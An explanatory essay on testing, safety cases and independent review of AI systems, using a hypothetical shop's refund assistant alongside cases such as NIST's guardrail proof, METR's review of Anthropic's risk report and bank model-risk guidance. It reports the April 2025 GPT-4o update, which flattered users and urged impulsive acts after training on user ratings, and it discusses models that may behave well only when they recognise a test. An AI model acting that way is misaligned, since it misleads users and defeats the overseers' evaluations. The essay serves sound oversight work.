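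Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found that no single test was used by more than 80% of them. One team discovered a thousand-line file of completely untested code. Another realised that it could not tell if its worldwide service was performing badly in one country. The interviews also help explain why engineers value automation so much. The teams that released new models gradually usually did so because their release software made it easy. One team without such software had tried a gradual release once and found it so painful that it never wanted to do another.

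The scorecard's creators compared the scores with their own impressions of the systems, but did not report whether high-scoring systems failed less often. Many of the tests also concern training data, which the shop can't inspect because another company trained its model.

By 2025, similar advice had reached the public sector. That June, testers from across the UK government published a beta version of a shared framework, according to CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a post from the Central Digital and Data Office. The framework, Boban's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (2025), has 11 principles and nine groups of tests. It tells teams to retest whenever the data, the model or the surrounding software changes, and encourages them to build tests into their automated release process. In one example, a team re-runs every test after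 each monthly model update, 98% of the tests pass, and the team reviews the rest.

Boban's framework is less strict than the strictest engineering view. Testing ends in a report with a recommendation on whether to release the system, and senior people then decide. The framework also lets teams test low-risk systems less, so a department need not test a tool that corrects typing errors as much as one that assesses benefit claims.

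Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), two US defence researchers at MITRE, urge the Department of Defense in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* to stop treating testing as a single event and start producing evidence about risk at the beginning of a project. Lanus, Meno and Freeman (2025), also US defence researchers, match the testing schedule to how a system changes in their *Tailorable Risk-Informed AI Test and Evaluation Strategy (TRAITES) Framework*. If nobody will alter a system after release, one test at the end of development may be enough. If developers update it at intervals, they need to test it at least as often, or they will miss faults. If it keeps learning in use, its operators need to test it almost continuously. Since they cannot test every input, they have to choose which events will trigger a test and keep a long enough history to recognise drift.

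The refund assistant needs testing more often than once per fortnightly release. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends re-running a fixed set of important cases whenever the model, the instructions, the search method or the underlying documents change. The shop can't follow that rule for model changes it doesn't hear about, so it has to rely on nightly runs to catch any faults they cause. A fault that appears at noon can still affect customers until the next morning.

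### How many cases are enough

Nobody has yet tested the assistant on messages in Spanish. Suppose the team tries 20 and the assistant gets them all right. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

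Twenty correct decisions are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 15%. The team would need about 150 Spanish messages with no errors to support a claim that the rate is below 2%, and 3,000 for a claim that it is below 0.1%.

The rule applies only to independent cases that resemble what customers send. Running one message 150 times shows how reliably the assistant handles that message, but almost nothing about how it handles Spanish. A collection of past failures is useful for checking that old faults have not come back. However, the team chose those cases because they were difficult, so the assistant's failure rate on them is not an estimate of its error rate among customers.

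This also makes the shop's main result look weaker. The assistant got 6 of 200 cases wrong in June and again in October. Even if those cases were a random sample of current requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate would run from about 1% to 6%, so the test cannot establish whether the assistant meets its 2% limit. A version with a true error rate of 3% has a 28% chance of passing by luck, with four or fewer of 200 cases wrong.

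### Why a test set wears out

Luck matters more when a team reuses the same test cases. Suppose the developers try five versions, each with a true error rate of 3%, and the versions make their mistakes independently. Each version has about a 28% chance of passing the 2% gate, so the chance that at least one passes is about 81% (1 − 0.72^5). In practice, versions of the same assistant tend to fail on the same cases, which lowers the figure. But a team that keeps adjusting the instructions until a version passes can still release one no better than the first.

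Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculated how many cases a team needs to guard against this. They started from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured rate is likely to be from the true one. In its two-sided form, the chance of an error larger than ε in a test of *n* independent cases is at most 2e^(−2*n*ε²). If the team will accept a chance δ of being misled, it needs

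*n* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 5 percentage points and a 5% chance of being misled, ε and δ are both 0.05 and *n* is 738.

Suppose the team wants to test *H* versions, all fixed before it sees any results. To keep the total chance of being misled at δ, it can allow each version a chance of only δ/*H*. The required number of cases becomes ln(2*H*/δ) / (2ε²), which is 1,431 for 32 versions.

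In an ordinary pipeline, though, developers see each result before they write the next version, so they learn something about the test cases from every pass or fail. After 32 results there are 2^32 possible sequences of passes and fails, more than four billion, and each could have led to a different version. To cover all of them, the team needs about ln(2 · 2^*H*/δ) / (2ε²) cases, where *H* is the number of results, or 5,174 cases for *H* = 32.

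Renggli and colleagues use a one-sided version of the inequality, which bounds the error in only one direction and gives slightly smaller numbers (600, 1,293 and 5,036). The table uses the two-sided version for the shop, with staff time again at four minutes a case and $25 an hour.

| How the team uses the test set | Cases for an error of at most 5 points | Cost of deciding the correct answers | Cases for an error of at most 1 point |
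|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 738 | $1,230 | 18,445 |
| 32 versions fixed in advance | 1,431 | $2,385 | 35,774 |
| 32 versions, each shaped by earlier results | 5,174 | $8,623 | 129,348 |

A margin of 5 points is useless for checking a 2% limit, since the true rate could be 7% when the measured rate is 2%. A margin of 1 point would be useful, but it would require 129,348 cases, which is about two and a half years of refund requests. If the developers submit ten changes a fortnight, they will use up their 32 results in just over six weeks.

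These numbers are more pessimistic than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate and results vary less when errors are rare. By the usual normal approximation, about 1,120 cases are enough to measure a 3% error rate to within one percentage point for a single version. That is a little over a week's requests and would cost the shop about $1,900.

Renggli and colleagues offer several ways to reduce the labelling, such as having people label only the cases on which the new version disagrees with the old one. They tried methods of this kind on eight successive versions of a program that recognised emotions in messages. To measure improvements to within two points, the basic formula required 44,268 labelled cases, but their system needed no more than the 5,509 available. The savings may be harder to achieve at the shop, because the researchers' estimates of practical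 workloads allow two to five seconds per label, which is far too little time to read a complaint and consult a returns policy.

They also suggest controlling who sees the results. The software can send them to someone outside the development team, so that the requirement stays the same as for versions fixed in advance. Or it can count how often the team has used a test set and, when the allowance runs out, ask for a new one and give the developers the old cases for practice.

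The engineers want to run the tests on every change and show developers the results at once, but this wears out a test set fastest. The shop can avoid most of the problem by keeping two sets. Developers would use the visible 200 cases every day to find faults. The risk manager would keep a separate random sample of recent requests, which the developers never see, and run it once per release. Only the second set would give a fair estimate of the error rate, and the shop would still have to replace it from time to time as customers and products change.

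### What NIST's proof shows about fixed rules

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that, in its view, supports moving from "one and done" security to continuous monitoring and updating. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev, who works at NIST, applies the idea to guardrails, the checks that stop an AI system from acting on forbidden prompts.

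The proof considers statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n*", where *x* is a forbidden prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of length *n* or less, so the statement must be true for some prompts. If the guardrails could verify it for one of them, someone could write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the guardrails accept a proof. Apart from a fixed amount of code, this program needs only the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. For a large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n* but outputs *x*, which contradicts the statement. So the guardrails can never verify the statement for such an *n*, even when it is true.

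Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any fixed policy is broader than the formal argument supports. The unprovable statement concerns the length of programs that output a prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without knowing that length. A filter that refused every message would be impractical, but it would let no attack through. Similarly, if the shop's payment code correctly rejects every refund above $200, a customer cannot get a larger refund by rewording the request.

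There are better practical reasons to expect guardrails to fail. Vassilev cites a growing number of attacks, including recent findings of almost complete success against AI agents. He also notes that real systems limit the length of prompts, so the number of possible prompts is finite, but far too large to test them all.

The advice about monitoring is separate from the theorem, which doesn't give a failure rate or a testing frequency. The advice calls for people to search for new attacks, updates to block the attacks they find, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly. NIST describes the goal in economic terms, as making new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. For the shop, this means adding each newly discovered trick to the overnight test set. It also means keeping the $200 cap in ordinary code, because an assistant that handles all 150 hostile messages correctly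 may still fail on the next one.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

The most serious objection to this approach is that a pipeline can detect only the failures that somebody has decided to measure. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

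OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing. Results on fixed sets of prompts, which covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, mostly looked good. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with harm by malicious users.

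Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company had to choose between the favourable figures and the testers' impressions, and it released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

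The A/B test was also less independent of training than it looked. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI counted the same kind of ratings when it judged the test. If users tend to reward agreeable answers, their ratings would have pushed the model towards flattery and then improved its test results. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem.

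Willison (2025), an independent software developer, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers. The refund assistant could fail in a similar way. It might decide every request correctly but start advising customers it has refused on how to word their next claim. The shop's 200 cases test only the decisions, so the error rate would stay the same while false claims increased.

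OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and monitored it over the weekend. On Sunday night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence for them is a tester's judgement and the metrics look good. It also planned to let some users try certain versions early, give hands-on testing more weight, and publish known limitations with each update.

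Engineers can reply that OpenAI's tests were incomplete, and that the remedy was to add the missing test for sycophancy. Once in the pipeline, that test runs on every version, whereas a perceptive tester may be unavailable. Monitoring and rollback are also parts of a good pipeline, and here they limited the problem to a few days. People at OpenAI, not an automatic gate, weighed the evidence and chose to release the version. A pipeline could treat a tester's unease as a failed check and hold the version until someone resolves the concern in writing.

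A more recent case supports both sides. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's programming assistant to three changes made in March and April 2026. One contained a bug that made the assistant lose its earlier reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The bug got past human and automated reviewers, several kinds of test and the company's own staff, who use the product. Another change, an instruction to write more briefly, showed no problems in weeks of internal testing. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance.

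The engineers can fairly say that a broader set of tests would have caught the second fault before release, and that human review did no better than automated tests on the first. Anthropic drew much the same lesson and said it would run a broad suite of tests for every change to the assistant's instructions and release riskier changes gradually. But users had to complain before anyone ran the right test. By promising to block releases on a tester's judgement, OpenAI also conceded that automated results cannot be the whole record.

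How much this matters depends on whether the organisation can undo the harm. The shop can absorb a few bad refunds while it writes a new test case, and OpenAI restored its old model in about a day. A laboratory that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot take them back. It has to find the missing test before release, but the people who wrote the existing tests will find it hard to notice what they left out.

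## The case for independent challenge

A team that misunderstands its own system will usually write tests that contain the same misunderstanding. If the shop's developers believe that customers always return whole orders, they will write test cases only for whole orders. The assistant will pass them, and further testing will only make the developers more confident. People who favour independent challenge therefore want somebody who had no part in building the system to attack the team's reasoning and to have the power to stop a release.

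A second check is worth much less if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the developers. Suppose the developers miss 30% of serious faults, and a reviewer working alone also misses 30%. If the faults each misses are unrelated, both will miss 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If the reviewer reads only the developers' tests and accepts their assumptions, the figure could stay close to 30%.

People may also have a motive to dismiss a problem. A developer who has spent two weeks on a release and sees the assistant fail the scratched-lamp test has a reason to decide that the expected answer was wrong. The operations director set the 2% limit, granted the exception to it and can override the release gate, so both the register and the pipeline depend on someone who wants the assistant in use. Someone who notices a problem may also be unable to act on it. OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was off about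 the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and the company released it anyway.

### How US banks check their models

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold, and a department that earns money from a model has little reason to find fault with it. In April 2011 two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7. They expected banks to have each model validated by people with no stake in it and to review it at least once a year. Their guiding principle was effective challenge, which they thought depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted the guidance in 2017.

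The three agencies replaced the earlier guidance on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. The revised guidance defines model risk as the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output, and it separates two things that a single risk score tends to combine.

Inherent risk comes from the model itself: its complexity, the quality of its inputs, gaps in its data, and the number and importance of its assumptions. Materiality depends on how much of the business relies on the output (exposure) and what the output is for (purpose). The shop's refund assistant and its tool for drafting product descriptions could run on the same supplier's model and have similar inherent risk. But the assistant approves about 600 refunds a week, which at $60 each comes to nearly $1.9 million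 a year, while a clumsy product description costs very little, so the shop should spend its reviewer's time on the assistant. For an immaterial model, the agencies accept that a bank may do no more than identify it, monitor it and watch for conditions that would make it material.

A sound model can still carry high risk if people misuse it. If the shop's staff started asking the refund assistant to settle warranty disputes, its test results would still be good, but they wouldn't apply to this new use.

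The agencies also ask banks to assess aggregate risk, which arises when models depend on one another or rely on the same assumptions, data or methods. If the refund assistant, the stock-ordering tool and the cash forecast all rely on returns staying at last winter's level, one faulty batch of kettles could produce a rush of refund claims, an order for more of the same kettles and an overly optimistic forecast in the same week. Even if each team has tested its own tool properly, someone still has to compare the assumptions of all three, which is no development team's job.

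Validation is the formal check of whether a model performs as expected and where its limits are. The agencies divide it into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Reviewers examine the model's design, its data and the assumptions behind them, compare its output with what actually happened, and monitor it as products, customers and markets change. At the shop, a reviewer would ask why 200 requests from last winter should represent this autumn's, and would then compare the assistant's refusals with the complaints that customers later won.

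Validation normally comes before first use. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, the agencies suggest telling the people affected about the model's limits, and restricting its use or watching it more closely. A model bought from a vendor still needs validation, even when the vendor keeps its code and data secret. A bank that customises the model should also document and justify its changes. For the shop, those changes would be the instructions it writes for the assistant.

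Effective challenge is critical analysis of a model by people with enough expertise to criticise it, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation "to effect any change". Nobody at the shop has all three. The lead engineer has the expertise but built the assistant. The risk manager is independent but can't read the code and can be overruled by a director. The auditor visits once a year. The shop could get closer by pairing the risk manager with an engineer from another team and giving them a joint veto.

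The 2026 text is less strict than its predecessor about who does this work. The agencies now write that the quality of validation depends on its rigour and effectiveness, rather than on how a bank organises its risk department. Small organisations that can't afford a separate validation unit may welcome this change. Strict supporters of independence would worry that a bank could use it to justify letting developers' close colleagues do the checking.

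A team building on a language model can use the guidance only by analogy. The agencies exclude generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which acts on a user's behalf, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". They also exclude simple rules. Even if the shop were a giant bank, the guidance would therefore cover neither its old 30-day refund program, which is a simple rule, nor its new AI assistant. The agencies still expect a bank to use its own risk management to decide on controls for such tools.

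The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks with unusual exposure to models may find it relevant. It isn't enforceable in itself. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, says the agencies plan to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". The agencies base the guidance on fifteen years of supervisory experience but publish no figures on whether banks with stronger challenge lose less money.

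### Writing a safety case for the refund assistant

A reviewer needs a definite argument to challenge, and a safety case provides one. It is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Test results alone don't show which results the team is relying on or why. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades.

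The central claim has to be specific enough that it could be wrong. "The assistant is safe" is too vague, but "at most 2% of the assistant's decisions in November will contradict the returns policy" is specific enough. The evidence is what the team has observed, and the argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. Assumptions are what the argument needs but the team has not shown. Before anyone looks for objections, the team should also write down the one that would defeat the claim.

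The shop's exception to its 2% limit ends on 2 November 2026, so the team writes this case for the version it wants to release that day:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | From 2 to 30 November, at most 2% of the assistant's decisions on requests in English will contradict the returns policy, with staff deciding damage claims above $100 |
| Evidence | The assistant got 12 of 1,200 cases wrong (1%) in a random sample of October requests that the developers had never seen |
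| Argument | With 12 errors in 1,200, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.7%, so the true rate in October was probably below 2%, and November will be similar |
| Assumptions | The clerk who decided the correct answers was right; November's requests will resemble October's; the supplier will not change the model |
| Objections that would defeat the claim | A second clerk, working separately, disagrees with the first often enough to push the error rate above 2%; something in November changes what customers ask for |

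Preparing the sample cost $2,000 in staff time. The risk manager spends another $2,000 to have a second clerk decide all 1,200 cases without seeing the first clerk's answers. The clerks disagree on 48 cases, and the head of customer service settles each one. In several of these, the first clerk and the assistant had made the same mistake, so the test had counted the assistant's decision as correct. The assistant's errors rise from 12 to 19, or 1.6%, with a confidence interval from about 1.0% to 2.5%. The measured rate is still below 2%, but the evidence no longer supports the claim because the interval extends above 2%.

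The risk manager refuses to accept it. The team could test more cases, but it prefers to let staff decide all damage claims, the remedy the shop named on 5 October. Damage claims made up 240 of the 1,200 cases and 11 of the 19 errors. Removing them leaves 8 errors in 960 cases and an interval from about 0.4% to 1.6%. The shop chose this remedy weeks before the results, so nobody could have picked damage claims to improve the figure. Choosing which cases to remove after seeing the results would normally make such a figure suspect. Staff will decide about 190 more claims each week, at a cost of about $16,500 a year.

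The risk manager then notices that the shop's biggest sale of the year starts on 27 November. October's requests are weak evidence about what customers will ask during a week of discounts and last-minute gifts, so the claim will now expire on 20 November. Neither change required knowledge of machine learning.

A safety case is easier to write if the team starts early, because the claim determines what data the team needs. Pomales and Charnetzki recommend an early start for defence AI.

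Laboratories that train the most capable models now publish arguments of a similar form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Claim 3 is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour in general and is still unknown to the company. Four narrower claims support it, but each is weaker than the conclusion, with two using the word "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely".

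Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. One possible shared reason, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could undermine both the experience with earlier models and the assessment of the current ones, each of which supports one of the four narrower claims. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude may well find mistakes, but it is hard to count Anthropic's own model as an independent reviewer of a document about whether Claude models can be trusted.

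### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has evaluated models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories for years. It relies on donations and takes no payment for this work, although the companies give it access and free use of their models, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In 2026 it reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports under quite different terms, and the differences help show how much access matters.

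In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's argument about catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating AI research. An updated version covers changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. October's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the August report. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but made no redactions. Reviewers who work only from a company's own report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they can't learn much about evidence that the company left out.

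METR went much further for its November publications. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time evaluators worked inside Anthropic and conducted about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team saw a private version of the August report and internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

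In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation by AI is a plausible cause.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97,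 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers would have taken it to mean that the company was safely below its threshold, when its own staff were unsure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but concludes that the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. Outsiders had only the public version, so they could not have discovered the difference in wording.

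METR made its own estimate for October. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, and other reasonable versions of it gave 1.1 to 2.9. Access mattered here too, because the results for unreleased models make it much harder to defend the view that there was a single jump with no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at released models could argue for that view.

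METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot check it. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers. METR had kept the right to tell readers that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This right is valuable because readers who know that evidence is missing can trust the conclusion less.

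Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. In the week METR published, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's review may have influenced that decision, but the timing alone can't prove that it did.

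METR had the expertise and considerable independence needed for effective challenge under the banks' definition, but it lacked the standing to get anything changed. It could publish its disagreement but not hold back a model. Anthropic also controlled what METR examined. Halfway through the review, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. Because Anthropic had invited METR in, the case is poor evidence of what reviewers would find at a company that had something to hide.

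### The White House Accord

Outside review of this kind may soon be more common in the United States. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes them in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

On 3 December, the White House set dates for putting the Accord into practice. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its own work within limits, are due by 31 January 2027.

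Awkwardly, the companies must choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. They also have only four weeks to do it, while METR needed eleven to investigate one question at one company. How useful the auditors are will depend on what their contracts let them read and whom they can report to. An auditor limited to the public version of a risk report would have missed the gap between "not yet by a factor of 2" and 1.97, and one with full access who reports only to management might find such a gap without the public hearing of it.

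### Cost, delay and dependence

Independent challenge can cost more than it is worth. Suppose the shop hires a reviewer for two days per release at $800 a day. With 26 releases a year, that would cost $41,600, which is more than the $28,600 a year the shop expected to lose to forbidden refunds after its October changes. The shop could instead apply the banks' idea of materiality and pay for reviews only of major changes, such as a new model or a new type of claim. Four reviews a year would cost $6,400.

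Cost is a weak excuse for a leading laboratory to avoid independent challenge. METR's investigation took roughly half a year of one person's working time, and the company involved was preparing for what might become the largest stock market debut in history.

A better objection is that review causes delay. Two days is a fifth of the shop's release cycle, and a reviewer with a veto could also hold up a repair. If a supplier's update starts leaking customers' addresses on a Friday night, nobody should have to wait for the risk manager before switching the assistant off. The veto should therefore apply only to changes that give the assistant more freedom, and the team should always be able to restore an earlier version or hand decisions back to staff. Much of the review can also happen during development, because the reviewer can challenge the claim and its assumptions before the final version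 exists.

Paid auditors are the hardest part of the case to defend, because an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In their experiment, the researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central pool and had some of the readings taken again. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

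The air pollution result is a reason for concern about AI companies hiring their own auditors, even though air pollution is much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model and a reading is easier to repeat than an eleven-week investigation. METR refuses payment, which helps, but it still depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. A common fund with assigned auditors would deal with the conflict over payment, but auditors would still depend on companies for access unless they had a legal right to see the evidence.

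Expertise is also scarce. In its November assessment, METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Such conflicts will recur because frontier laboratories want to employ the people who are able to judge their research. The shortage is less serious for ordinary organisations. For example, the shop's most damaging objection came from a second clerk who knew the returns policy.

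Safety cases also carry a risk, because the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had completed its safety case the year before without identifying the danger. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. The faulty case was accepted even though an outside company had acted as independent adviser.

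Supporters of independent challenge can answer that the adviser did not challenge anything, and that a reviewer should have to do more than read and approve. The reviewer could be given the raw data as well as the finished argument, and be required to write the best case against release. At the shop, the risk manager might write a single page arguing that the assistant should not go live on 2 November. The operations director would have to answer it in writing before the release software accepted the new version.

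## Does testing time survive the pressure to release?

Testing comes near the end of a release cycle, so earlier delays tend to shorten it. If a payment bug delays the shop's team by two days, the developers can drop a feature, move the release date or test less. Of these, only testing less will go unnoticed outside the team that week.

Supporters of frameworks want the organisation to require testing and pay for it, so that cutting it means breaking a rule. Engineers trust automation more, because overnight tests take up no working time and a manager gains nothing by cancelling them. Supporters of independent challenge doubt that a team will protect testing time from its own deadline, and they want someone outside the team to have the power to delay a release.

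The engineers are right about work that software can repeat. But a deadline threatens the time that people need for testing. The second clerk who checked the answers in the shop's October sample needed 80 hours for 1,200 cases. People also have to read the failures and think of attacks that nobody has tried.

### Reserving people or days

The simplest way to protect testing time is to reserve a fixed share of the team's capacity. The shop's six developers have 60 working days between them each fortnight, so reserving 30% would give testing 18 days. But almost anything can count as testing. A manager can count time spent on the payment bug against the reserve because somebody had to test the repair. A fixed share also doesn't depend on what has changed, so a fortnight of spelling corrections gets the same 18 days as a move to a new model.

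There is little evidence on what share of project time should go to testing. In a 2024 opinion piece for Federal News Network, David Colwell, an executive at Tricentis, proposed 70% to 80% for AI, compared with 35% to 50% for ordinary business software. He gave no data, and Tricentis sells testing software, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure.

This ratio is also easy to misread. Colwell compared testing time with development time, so 70% to 80% means that testing takes 41% to 44% of the two combined. If the shop spends three days testing and seven developing, its ratio is 43%, which Colwell would consider normal for ordinary software. To reach his range for AI, it would need to spend a little over four days in ten on testing. The ratio also rises when development gets faster. If AI tools let the developers do seven days' work in two, the same three days of testing becomes 150%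 of development time.

A shortened testing window is harder to hide when the minimum is set in days, because the dates show it. The shop could require three full working days between the last change to a version and its release. If a developer rewords the instructions on the second day, the team has spent two days testing a version that customers will never use, so the three days have to restart with every change. That gives developers a reason to leave small faults unfixed late in the window. The window also guarantees only time, so the team can spend all three days on the next version's features without testing the current one.

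### Vetoes, freezes and lighter tests

A release gate with a named veto holder makes one person answerable for cutting testing short. In the Central Digital and Data Office's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a model for UK public bodies, that person is the senior responsible owner, the official accountable for the decision to go live.

A veto over release can fail to protect testing time even when the risk manager who holds it is honest and independent. Less testing finds fewer failures, so if testing is cut, the risk manager would have hardly any evidence to support a delay. The veto works only if missing results count as a reason to hold the release, which means the team has to show that it did the tests.

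A change freeze is a period in which nobody may alter the system. The shop could have frozen the assistant from 20 November until the end of its big sale, so that testers had a version that didn't change. But developers tend to rush changes in before a freeze, and the rest have to wait until it ends. At ten changes a fortnight, a three-week freeze leaves 15 waiting. If the team releases them all together, it will struggle to work out which one caused a fault.

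The freeze doesn't stop the supplier from changing its model either. The Central Digital and Data Office wants a service to pause when a supplier changes its model, until the team has validated it again. Since staff took over damage claims on 2 November, the assistant has decided about 800 of the shop's 1,000 weekly requests. At four minutes a request, pausing it for the busiest week of the year would give staff another 53 hours of work, so the director would be tempted to find a reason not to pause.

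Lighter testing for low-risk changes leaves more time to test riskier ones. In the UK model, a new prompt for a low-risk service needs only a colleague's review and a log entry. For the most critical services, the same change needs approval from a board, a gradual release and a rehearsal of how to undo it.

The weak point is deciding what counts as low risk, since the person who wants to release a change is often the one who classifies it. In October, one added sentence about photographs looked harmless but raised the assistant's rate of wrong decisions to 4.5%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, suggests that any claim that some kind of work needs no review should be backed by a run of checks that find no serious faults. If the shop would accept a serious fault in 1% of its wording changes, the rule that gave the 150 Spanish messages requires 300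 such checks, which would take more than a year at ten changes a fortnight. Until then, the shop has little basis for exempting wording changes.

### An error budget for the refund assistant

An error budget is the number of failures a team allows itself in a given period. When the team has used up the budget, its developers stop work on new features and spend their time on testing and repairs until the system is reliable again. The method comes from the engineers who keep large websites running. It is appealing because developers and operations engineers agree on the rule before a dispute arises.

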